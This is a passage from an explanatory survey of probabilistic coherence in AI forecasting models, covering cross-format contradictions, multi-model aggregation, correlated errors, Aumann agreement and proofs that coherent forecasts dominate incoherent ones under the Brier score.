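| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.25 means the two answers differed by 0.5, as when a model gives a probability of 0.2 in Russian and 0.7 in English. The first two columns are not directly comparable because a median hides large contradictions if they affect fewer than half of the cases. Contradictions within a format were also substantial for some types of claim. For claims and their negations alone, Dragonevskiy found that the smallest model's median profit was 0.47 in Russian and 0.17 in English.

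The largest model did worst on facts it had probably not learned well. For claims about capital cities and people's ages, the median profit from negations and rewordings was zero. It was 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. A model reaches that maximum if it gives a claim and its negation both a probability of 1, or both a probability of 0.

This may not be the effect of style that the two-author argument predicts, because Dragonevskiy did not trace the answers back to Russian and English authors who disagreed. The models may be better at one language, or the method of extracting probabilities may have failed. Dragonevskiy discarded the first run because a Cyrillic option letter matched the beginning of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. The comparison also leaves out the numbered format because it was too unreliable.

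Dragonevskiy later added a penalty for contradictions between formats to a model's training, and the contradictions became smaller. This shows that training can reduce the contradictions, but not that the original training caused them. A more direct test would train models on artificial texts with different values of $\rho$ and check whether the gap between each model's answers tracks $\rho$. These results may not apply to current AI forecasters, because the models are very small and the claims were not about future events.

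### When confidence looks like coherence

The near-zero medians for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models are less impressive given how confident the models were. If a model is certain that a claim is true or false, and answers the claim's negation and rewordings to match, it can pass many coherence tests without weighing any evidence.

Dragonevskiy measured the models' confidence with a score that is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, and in every type of test about nine in ten of its answers were above roughly 0.95 or below 0.05. The tests included claims about fictional things, for which 0.5 would often have been the honest answer. At least part of the apparent improvement in coherence with size may therefore be an increase in unjustified confidence. This was less of a problem for SmolLM3-3B, which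 was much more confident about real things than fictional ones.

A model can be certain of contradictory answers, so confidence doesn't guarantee coherence. But it does make models' coherence difficult to compare. Li and colleagues therefore also compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B on only the questions where both gave similar probabilities that a label applied. There, the average gap between a pair's total and 1 was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen when they used Qwen's chance of a "yes". So confidence alone doesn't explain Jev's greater coherence.

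### Are forecasts about the distant future less coherent?

If the comparison with markets holds, an AI's contradictions should not grow just because the outcome is further away. Andrews and Sarkar provide some evidence on this from questions about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead.

| Time until the target day | Average arbitrage profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
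| Two years | 0.0080 | 0.0064 to 0.0099 |
| Five years | 0.0070 | 0.0056 to 0.0088 |
| Ten years | 0.0077 | 0.0060 to 0.0096 |

The model's incoherence shows no sign of growing from two years to ten. For traders who want a 5% annual return, the largest price gap that waiting can explain is about four times as large at ten years as at two. If the model's incoherence had grown in the same proportion, it would have been about 0.033 at ten years.

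All three figures are more than three times the next-day baseline of 0.0021. The greater distance might explain the difference, but so might the wording. Unlike the baseline prompt, the long-range prompts define the target day, explain that the question is not about the total return until then, and tell the model to assume that the stock will still be trading. If a remark about coffee can increase incoherence, these additions might too. Adding similar conditions to a next-day question would help separate the effect of wording from the effect of distance.

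Comparing the three long-range figures with one another avoids this problem, because their prompts differ only in the number of years. But the model had the same 60 past returns each time, so it could have based its answers on the same counts whatever the year. Questions about elections or new technologies would be a harder test, because today's evidence becomes less useful the further ahead the model has to forecast.

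## When should different AI systems be expected to keep disagreeing?

Suppose two AI systems each give coherent answers, but one gives a bill a 0.55 chance of becoming law this year and the other gives it 0.65. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. One may have more recent training data, or a search tool that found a report of a committee vote. Their developers may have trained them on different texts, leaving one with a higher starting estimate of how often such bills become law. The systems may also interpret the question differently, just as Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts on Trump had different rules.

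Different AI systems can keep disagreeing for as long as their evidence and training differ, because no trader can close the gap between their forecasts and each developer can change only its own model.

### When must two forecasters agree?

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) suggests that such gaps should disappear once forecasters talk to each other. It proves that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and update them correctly on different evidence, and their updated probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

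Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where Ann and Ben start out considering every bias equally likely. Ann sees one toss land heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. Ben sees a different toss land tails and puts that chance at 1/3. When they exchange these probabilities, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they don't know how many tosses the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, because Ben's 1/3 could also come from one head and three tails. But they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging their revised probabilities.

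Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two forecasters agree. In another of Aumann's examples, there are four equally likely outcomes, 1 to 4, and event A is "1 or 4". Ann learns only whether the outcome is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is 4. Suppose the outcome is 1. Ann gives A a probability of 1/2, Ben gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. But Ben can't rule out outcome 3, and if the outcome were 3, Ann would not know whether Ben's number was 1/3 or 1.

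If Ben now announces 1/3, both know that the outcome isn't 4. If it were 3, Ann would now give A a probability of 0. Ann repeats 1/2, so Ben learns that the outcome is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof is as follows. If the two numbers are common knowledge, Ann and Ben both know that the truth lies in a certain set of outcomes, and Ann's number is the same throughout that set. Her evidence divides the set into parts. A's probability in each part is Ann's number, and so is its probability in the whole set. By the same reasoning, A's probability in the whole set is also Ben's number, so the two numbers are equal.

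Separate AI systems don't meet these conditions. They usually don't see each other's forecasts, and their different training gives them different priors. Their training data could count as evidence added to a shared prior, in the spirit of the economist John Harsanyi, only if they learned from it by Bayes' rule. The contradictions within single models show that they don't follow the rules of probability exactly. A model that gives an event 0.55 in one session and 0.65 in another also has no single probability that could become common knowledge.

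Agreement does not guarantee a good forecast. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Ben sees the other, and each forecasts whether the coins match. Both give a probability of 1/2, yet together they have enough evidence to be certain. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an equivalent example. It proves that forecasters who nearly agree are close to the best estimate from their combined evidence if each one's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. This condition is plausible for two systems that read similar news reports, but not for two systems whose evidence is useful only when combined, as with the coins.

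### What can a gap between two systems show?

A contradiction within one system is stronger evidence against that system than a disagreement with another, because at least one of its own answers must be wrong. When two systems disagree, the other system may be the only one at fault, or neither may be. This difference is smaller for a model that searches the web, because it may find different articles in two sessions.

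An evaluator can learn more from a disagreement by giving both systems the same documents and the same exact question. At most one of two different probabilities can then be the best use of that information. If the best probability is $p^*$ and the systems give $a$ and $b$, their expected Brier scores are worse than the best possible by an average of

$$\frac{(a-p^*)^2+(b-p^*)^2}{2}\ \ge\ \frac{(a-b)^2}{4}.$$

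This average is at least 0.0025 for forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65, and at least 0.0625 for forecasts of 0.2 and 0.7. The evaluator can calculate this minimum before the outcome is known, but can't tell from it which system is responsible. The calculation also assumes that the information supports a single best probability, which is doubtful if two different priors are equally reasonable.

Outcomes from similar questions can help identify which of two disagreeing systems is worse. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a method that collects the cases in which one model's probability is well above the other's. It compares each model's average forecast for these cases with how often the event happened, then corrects the model that is further off.

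Suppose there are 400 such questions, the systems' forecasts average 0.65 and 0.55, and the event happened 52% of the time. The higher average is 0.13 too high, about five times the standard error. Subtracting 0.13 from each of that system's forecasts would improve its Brier score on these questions by 0.13², or about 0.017.

Roth and colleagues prove that repeating this procedure soon produces two models that agree on almost every case. Each correction reduces a model's error, but the process stops when the models agree, and both may still be far from accurate at that point. The method helps with questions about 2035 only if they resemble questions that have already resolved.

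### Coherent parts, incoherent whole

A disagreement between systems becomes a contradiction when a program combines their answers. Suppose one system gives A a probability of 0.10 and not-A 0.90, while another gives each 0.50. A program that takes the probability of A from the first system and that of not-A from the second gets 0.10 and 0.50, which add up to 0.60 instead of 1. The shortfall of 0.40 equals the difference between the two systems' probabilities for A.

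*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies AI agents that send each part of a problem to a different specialist model and assemble the answers. Kotawala proves that coherent models guarantee coherent combined answers only if no logical constraint connects the events that different models handle. If one model forecasts the weather and another forecasts a football match, any coherent answers will fit together. But if one forecasts a Republican victory and another a Democratic victory in the same election, they could each give 0.6, and the probabilities of two outcomes that can't both happen would sum to more than 1.

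Averaging avoids the problem if every system answers every question, because an average of coherent forecasts is coherent. In the example of A and not-A, it gives 0.30 and 0.70. But with four systems, this takes four times as many answers.

Kotawala gives an extreme example from a test of 100 questions, each with several possible answers. The question was which sector would produce the largest initial public offering by a US AI start-up in 2026: infrastructure, model labs, applications or other. Four models each answered a yes-or-no question about one sector, with no information about the other three. They gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71.

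Each of these forecasts is coherent by itself, but together they add up to 2.50, and exactly one sector can win. A bettor who sells one ticket on each sector collects 2.50, pays out 1.00 and keeps 1.50. Dividing that by the total stake of 4 gives an arbitrage profit of 0.375. The nearest coherent forecasts are each 0.375 lower, at 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. Kotawala's own measure of incoherence is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the original and coherent forecasts, which is about 0.75 here.

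No two models in this example answered the same question, so it does not show that they disagreed. One model might also have given a total above 1 if it had answered the four questions separately. Kotawala's main experiment isolates the effect of disagreement. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, answered all the questions in 469 groups, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. A program then picked a model at random for each question and combined the chosen answers. It did this four times for each group, producing 1,876 combinations.

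| How the questions were related | Share of combinations that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes can happen | 94% |
| An event and its opposite | 66% |
| Two events, and whether at least one happens | 43% |
| Two events, and whether both happen | 33% |

The program would pick the same model for both questions in about a quarter of the opposite pairs, so at most about 75% of those pairs could be incoherent. The last two relationships mostly set limits instead of requiring an exact sum, so models can disagree more without their combined forecasts being incoherent.

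Random variation is not the main cause of the incoherence. Each answer was an average of eight samples, and averaging 32 instead made almost no difference in a test with three of the models. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22 to 60% of the incoherence remained, depending on the relationship. The rest apparently came from differences between models.

With stronger models, the contradictions were smaller but no less frequent. On the questions with several possible outcomes, a group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had an average incoherence of 0.072 on Kotawala's measure, down from 0.118, but 98% of its combinations were incoherent.

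Kotawala also tried showing the specialists the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other specialists' earlier answers. Across 20 questions, average incoherence fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no combination became fully coherent. The specialists couldn't see each other's revised answers, so they had no way to coordinate even when they knew the rule.

### What the contradictions cost a bettor

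Kotawala then estimated how much a bettor would lose by using the combined forecasts instead of the nearest coherent ones. The bettor divides a stake among the events in proportion to their stated probabilities. The loss is the difference between the two sets of forecasts in the natural logarithm of the share placed on the event that happened, measured in nats. A loss of 0.115 nats means ending up with about 11% less money at the same odds.

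The average loss was 0.115 nats over 1,770 bets, counting the loss as zero for the 518 bets in which the number of events that came true was not exactly one. On the other 1,252 bets, the average was 0.168 nats. Kotawala also tried two betting rules that make the bettor's beliefs coherent before dividing the stake. Their average loss on the same 1,252 bets was 0.006 nats, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

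The pair of 0.10 for A and 0.50 for not-A helps explain the fall. A bettor who divides the stake in proportion to these numbers puts 17% on A and 83% on not-A. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.30 and 0.70, so correcting the forecasts changes this bet considerably. But a bettor who works out the coherent pair before betting puts 30% on A either way, so correcting the forecasts makes no difference, even though the original pair is just as contradictory. The loss of 0.115 nats therefore depends on how the bettor uses the forecasts, as well as on their incoherence.

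### Agreement can come from a shared mistake

Two systems can also agree because they make the same mistake. Each forecast equals the best available probability, plus an error that the systems share, plus an error of the system's own. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels the shared error. If the shared error is typically 0.15 and each system's own error is typically 0.05, the forecasts will typically be about 0.07 apart, even though each is off by about 0.16.

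Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared errors in three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Spiro subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast to get its error, then correlated the errors between each pair of models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, averaging 0.77. It was almost the same without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

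Spiro concludes that the three models are barely more informative than one. But the correlation between the models' errors overstates how much their mistakes have in common, because the same outcome is part of every model's error. Suppose two forecasters correctly give heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss of a fair coin. They are off by 0.5 in the same direction every time, so their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake.

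If each forecast also contains an unrelated mistake with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance of each forecaster's error is 0.25 from the shared outcome plus 0.04 from the mistake. The correlation between the errors is then 0.25/0.29, or about 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's 0.77 even though the mistakes have nothing in common.

Some of Spiro's other results are better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by an average of 0.07 to 0.14. Their Brier scores were 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus community, so a better-informed forecaster could have avoided much of their error.

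Questions with several wrong answers offer a cleaner test, because two models can be wrong in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is higher for more accurate models and for models that share a developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

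Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a standard formula to convert the correlation between errors, $\rho$, into an effective number of independent forecasters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

One study tested small models on questions with known answers, many of them about popular misconceptions. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2. For Spiro's three models, the same formula gives 1.2, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 1.3. But this figure is calculated from the models' correlation, so it has the same problem.

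Part of the similarity comes from training models to produce answers that people or other models prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this training. The correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one.

Agreement between systems is weak evidence of accuracy unless the evaluator knows why they agree. If two systems disagree when given the same information, at least one is wrong, but even the better one may have an error that both share and that comparing their forecasts wouldn't reveal.

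### What would bring AI systems together?

Systems could converge by exchanging forecasts and reasons, which is the closest practical equivalent of Aumann's process. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 Metaculus questions. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, and revised its own. Schneider and Schramm scored the group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

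When all three models had the same background information, the exchange reduced log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, an improvement of about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. Here, convergence was some evidence of accuracy, apparently because the models reasoned differently about the question. The evidence is modest, though, since this was the only one of the four comparisons that was statistically significant.

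*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) found a similar benefit when three small models forecast 44 results at the 2026 World Cup. The forecasts they agreed on after a short discussion had better Brier scores than the average of their independent forecasts. When the task was to estimate the number of disks in a jar, seeing the other models' numbers helped, but discussing them helped more. Ideal forecasters could eventually reach agreement by exchanging numbers alone, but these models seem to benefit from explanations.

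Seeing the same market price can make AI systems' forecasts agree even if the systems never exchange information. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the Forecasting Research Institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prediction-market prices in its prompts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranks GPT-4.5 as the most accurate model tested at the time, with a Brier score of 0.101. If several systems copy the same price, their forecasts will be about as accurate as the market, but their agreement adds no evidence that the price is right.

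Copying market prices can also lose useful information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares an AI system with prices from heavily traded markets. The prices were more accurate, but a weighted average with about a third of the weight on the AI's forecasts was more accurate than either alone, so the AI's forecasts must have contained information that the prices did not. Systems can also use a price without repeating it. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which covers markets on the words that companies will use in earnings calls, models were better calibrated when they treated the price as a starting point to evaluate.

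Agreement between two models is harder to interpret when they share training data. They may agree because they learned the same facts or because they learned the same popular mistake, and their forecasts look the same in either case.

If seeing the same market prices is a major reason AI systems agree, they should disagree more on questions that have no public market. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions with the market price in the prompt, without it, and with an altered price. If the systems agree only when given a price, and their forecasts follow it even when it is wrong, the evaluator should count their matching forecasts as one.

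## What does incoherence prove about accuracy?

If a forecaster's answers contradict each other, some of the error is avoidable whatever the outcome, and an evaluator can calculate a minimum for the avoidable error before the outcome is known. This minimum is often small compared with the total error, so an incoherent forecaster can still be much more accurate than a coherent one.

### A better forecast in every outcome

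Under the Brier score, for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No set of forecasts has a lower penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. De Finetti showed this for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous proper scoring rule that adds up the penalties for the separate forecasts.

In an example adapted from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives heavy snow a probability of 0.95 and any snow at all 0.55. Heavy snow can't be more likely than any snow at all, so the forecasts are incoherent. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both. The table shows the sum of the squared errors of the two forecasts.

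| Outcome | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Light snow | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| No snow | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

The smallest improvement, 0.080, equals the squared distance between the two sets of forecasts, 0.20² + 0.20². This is no coincidence. Write $p$ for the incoherent forecasts, $q$ for the nearest coherent ones, and $v$ for the row of ones and zeros that describes the outcome. The total squared error of $p$ is then

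$$\|p-v\|^2=\|p-q\|^2+\|q-v\|^2+2\,(p-q)\cdot(q-v),$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The theorem follows if the last term is never negative.

To check this, move a small fraction $t$ of the way from $q$ towards $v$. Every point on this line is a weighted average of coherent forecasts, so it is coherent too. Its squared distance from $p$ is

$$\|p-q\|^2+2t\,(p-q)\cdot(q-v)+t^2\|q-v\|^2.$$

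If the middle term were negative, a small enough step would lead to a coherent point closer to $p$ than $q$ is. But $q$ is the closest, so the term can't be negative. Therefore

$$\|p-v\|^2-\|q-v\|^2\ \ge\ \|p-q\|^2$$

in every outcome, and the squared distance is a minimum for the avoidable error.

Dragonevskiy points out that the argument also works for an evaluator who checks only some of the rules of probability. The set of forecasts that obey those rules is larger, but it still contains every possible outcome and the straight line between any two of its points. Moving a forecast from outside this set to the nearest one inside it therefore improves the Brier score too. This is useful because nobody can check every rule for a long list of events.

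No other replacement can guarantee a larger improvement. Suppose the outcomes occur with probabilities that produce $q$. Replacing $p$ with any forecast $f$ then lowers the expected penalty by $\|p-q\|^2-\|f-q\|^2$, which is at most $\|p-q\|^2$. The improvement therefore can't exceed $\|p-q\|^2$ in every outcome. If $p$ is coherent, $q$ equals $p$ and the guaranteed improvement is zero.

### How much error does a contradiction explain?

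Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.9 and not-A a probability of 0.2, and A happens. The total squared error is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. The nearest coherent forecasts, 0.85 and 0.15, would have had a total of 0.045. The contradiction therefore proves that the forecaster could have avoided 0.005, a tenth of the error.

A rival who gives both A and not-A a probability of 0.5 is coherent, but has a total squared error of 0.50. That is ten times the incoherent forecaster's error if A happens. If A does not happen, the incoherent forecaster's error is 1.45 and the rival does better. On average, the incoherent forecaster has the lower error if the true chance of A is above about 0.68. The theorem doesn't rank these two forecasters, because it only compares a forecaster's probabilities with a repaired version of them.

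For one event asked about twice, the calculation is even simpler. Let $a$ and $b$ be the answers and $x$ the outcome. Then

$$\frac{(a-x)^2+(b-x)^2}{2}=\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-x\right)^2+\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2.$$

We can see why by writing each answer as the average of the two plus or minus half the gap between them. When we square the two errors and average them, the terms that contain both the average and the gap cancel. The mean Brier score of the two answers is therefore the score of their average plus the square of half the gap. Answers of 0.55 and 0.65 score 0.05² = 0.0025 worse than their average, whether or not the event happens. For more than two answers, the difference is their variance.

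The correction reduces the combined error of the two answers, but it may make one of them worse. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55 for the same event, and both are replaced with 0.60. If the event happens, the squared error of the first answer rises from 0.1225 to 0.16, while that of the second falls from 0.2025 to 0.16. A user who received only the 0.65 was better off without the correction.

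Small contradictions prove very little about accuracy, because the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score from removing them depends on the square of their size. Suppose $n$ forecasts have an arbitrage profit of $\ell$. Some coherent set of probabilities is within $\ell$ of every forecast, and every coherent set is at least $\ell$ away from at least one forecast. The guaranteed improvement is therefore between $\ell^2/n$ and $\ell^2$. GPT-OSS-120B's average profit for next-day stock returns was 0.0021, which guarantees an improvement of at most 0.0000044. Even the highest average among the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, 0.199, guarantees at most about 0.04, compared with the Brier score of 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

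### Errors that coherence cannot reveal

A forecaster who always says 50% never contradicts himself on an event and its opposite, or on two wordings of the same question. An evaluator can expose him by asking about three candidates of whom exactly one will win, since his answers add up to 150% instead of 100%, but many consistency tests contain only pairs of questions. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of logical reasoning, where a model that avoids committing to a claim or its negation can seem consistent without showing any knowledge. The paper calls this "vacuous coherence via abstention".

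At the other extreme, a forecaster who is certain of a false story can be perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who expects every stock to rise by exactly 150%. If a stock falls, this forecaster gets the worst possible Brier score on whether it would rise. Dragonevskiy's tests of small models suggested that unjustified confidence can even make a model look more coherent.

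More ordinary errors can also go unnoticed if they affect related answers in compatible ways. Let $e_1$ be the difference between a forecast for A and the best available probability, and $e_2$ the same for not-A. The total squared difference splits into two parts:

$$e_1^2+e_2^2=\frac{(e_1+e_2)^2}{2}+\frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{2}.$$

A consistency check on A and not-A measures only the error that moves the sum of their probabilities away from 1. Suppose the best probability for each is 0.5. If a forecaster gives both 0.6, each forecast is off by 0.1, and the check detects all of the error because the sum is 1.2. If the forecaster gives A 0.6 and not-A 0.4, the errors are just as large, but they cancel in the sum, so the check detects no error.

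If the evaluator instead asks about A twice in different words, the check measures only the difference between the two errors. Asking about A and not-A will reveal a tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes", which Spiro found in three older models, but asking about A twice may not. If the forecaster overestimates the chance of A however the question is asked, both tests can miss it.

We can also calculate how much of the error a test would detect if the errors were unrelated, equally large on average and as often positive as negative. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 would detect half of the error. The same check on ten candidates, of whom exactly one will win, would detect only a tenth. Asking about one event ten times would detect nine tenths, but unrelated errors are unrealistic in this case because one misleading news report can affect all ten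 answers. These fractions assume that the forecasts aren't close to 0 or 1.

### Coherence and calibration

Forecasts can be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often events happen, without being coherent, and they can also be coherent without being well calibrated. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions and the answer to 30 of them is "yes". A forecaster who always says 0.3 is perfectly calibrated. But if the list includes both an event and its opposite, the forecaster's probabilities for the two add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

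In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant forecaster like this one to argue that calibration is not enough. They add that calibration depends on which questions the evaluator includes. If the evaluator includes only the 70 questions whose answer was "no", the same forecaster is 0.3 too high every time.

Their set of tests, CoherenceBench, measures both properties on factual questions instead of forecasts. In the main experiment, they estimated the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, in its own answers. In one method, they asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. In another, they sampled sixteen answers and used the share that agreed.

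The model nearly always stated probabilities close to 1, although many of its answers were wrong. The stated probabilities' calibration error, a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.778, compared with 0.251 for the sampling method. But the stated probabilities looked more coherent on questions that required two facts. Confidence in the answer to such a question should not exceed confidence in the second step once the first fact is supplied. The stated probabilities broke this rule on 4.9% of questions, and the sampling method broke it on 31.0%.

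Matta and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the model's near-certainty about everything, which left little room for a violation. The same near-certainty produced large contradictions on another test. When the model gave several different answers to one question, their stated probabilities should have added up to 1, but the total was off by 5.055 on average.

The 31.0% figure probably exaggerates the incoherence, because a coherent forecaster can break the rule about two-step questions. Suppose a person is asked where a film's director was born. He is 90% sure that the director is Smith, and he knows that Smith was born in Paris, so he gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.9. The director is actually Jones, whose birthplace he can only guess, so his confidence falls once the question names Jones. He was wrong about the director but didn't contradict himself. Chance can also reverse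 the order of two similar confidence levels when each comes from only sixteen samples.

Calibration and coherence are distinct properties, but a change to a model can improve both. Matta and colleagues conclude that calibration is "orthogonal" to coherence, and one of their results supports this. Telling LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212, while the average difference in its confidence when questions were reworded hardly changed, from 0.498 to 0.488. But the same instruction also produced a 41% reduction in violations of the product rule, which links confidence in a two-step question to confidence in each step.

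### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem applies only if the evaluator is right about how the questions are related. Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrat and the Republican in an election 0.45 each, leaving 0.10 for an independent. An evaluator who forgets the independent would raise both probabilities to 0.5 so that they add up to 1. If the independent wins, this change increases the total squared error from 0.405 to 0.5. If the original forecasts were exactly right, it increases the expected error by 0.005.

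Kotawala proves that this reversal is possible whenever the recorded outcomes break the assumed relationship. Some outcomes broke it on questions about whether at least one of two events would happen. On these questions, the improvement from making the forecasts coherent was only 0.0027 and was not statistically significant.

The distance measure also has to match the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster gives the same event probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The arbitrage profit is based on the largest gap between the original answers and a coherent one, and 0.65 makes that gap as small as possible. If the event doesn't happen, changing all three answers to 0.65 worsens the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.4225. Changing them to their average, 0.6, which is the nearest coherent answer in squared distance, improves the score to 0.36. The arbitrage profit therefore correctly identifies a contradiction,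 but adopting the coherent forecasts used to calculate it can worsen the score.

Log loss needs a different correction. Hess and Levine show that when a forecaster answers the same question more than once, the correction replaces the answers with the geometric mean of their odds, so 0.5 and 0.99 both become about 0.91. This lowers log loss whether or not the event happens, but if it doesn't happen, the Brier score worsens from 0.62 to 0.83.

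If a scoring rule isn't proper, there may be no coherent forecast that does better whatever happens. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.2 for not-A then have a total penalty of 0.3 if A happens and 1.7 if it doesn't. These two totals add up to 2 for any pair of forecasts, so lowering one raises the other. However, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that the theorem holds for many proper rules that don't just add up the penalties for separate forecasts.

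### Is it always better to be less incoherent?

The standard theory classifies forecasters as either coherent or incoherent, which helps little if everyone is incoherent to some degree. Staffel (2015) discusses this problem in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, and philosophers have since asked whether smaller contradictions are better than larger ones.

De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* finds that reducing incoherence and improving accuracy are compatible but not equivalent. Moving forecasts any part of the way straight towards the nearest coherent ones guarantees better accuracy under suitable scoring rules, including the Brier score. For example, suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.9 and not-A a probability of 0.2. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.85 and 0.15, and moving halfway there gives 0.875 and 0.175. If A happens,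 this lowers the total squared error from 0.05 to 0.04625.

Other ways of removing the contradiction do not always reduce the error. The forecaster could leave not-A at 0.2 and lower A from 0.9 to 0.8. The new forecasts are coherent, but if A happens, their total squared error is 0.08, up from 0.05.

The philosopher Giacomo Molinari shows that De Bona and Staffel's measure of incoherence can be understood as the amount of guaranteed accuracy that a forecaster misses. A forecaster that is less incoherent by this measure misses less guaranteed accuracy, which seems to make it better if the forecasters are otherwise alike. But an evaluator who wants the most accurate forecaster also has to consider error that doesn't show up as incoherence.

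Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes Staffel's argument in *Unsettled Thoughts* that some move towards coherence always improves accuracy and reduces the possible loss to a Dutch book. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change, because the book has a plausible measure of accuracy but not of how useful forecasts are for decisions.

Which of two forecasters is more incoherent can also depend on luck. Boris Babic points out that an incoherent forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule can become more or less coherent depending on the evidence. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.5, "rain and the match goes ahead" 0.3, and "rain and the match is cancelled" 0.3. The last two should add up to 0.5, but their total is 0.1 too high. If it rains, the forecaster divides each by 0.5 and gets two probabilities of 0.6. These should add up to 1, but their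 total is 0.2 too high. If it stays dry, this contradiction no longer matters.

A forecaster with limited time may have to choose between accuracy and coherence. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that beyond a certain point, changes in reasoning that make people's judgements more accurate often make those judgements less coherent. A forecaster who applies one simple rule to every question may be perfectly consistent, while one who researches each question separately may be more accurate but contradict himself. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the second forecaster could still improve by making his answers coherent. But this takes time, which might improve the forecasts more if spent on further research.

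## Do consistency scores predict accuracy?

AI models that contradict themselves less also tend to forecast more accurately, according to three comparisons between models. A contradiction guarantees some error, but usually too little to explain this pattern, so contradictions must often accompany other mistakes. But more capable models may be better at both consistency and accuracy, in which case an evaluator would learn little from a consistency score beyond what a general test of ability would show.

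### From chess engines to forecasters

Programmers have long tested software by checking whether its outputs for related inputs are consistent, and researchers have used such checks on image-recognition systems and chatbots. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extended these checks to cases where people can't tell whether an answer is correct but know a rule that correct answers must obey.

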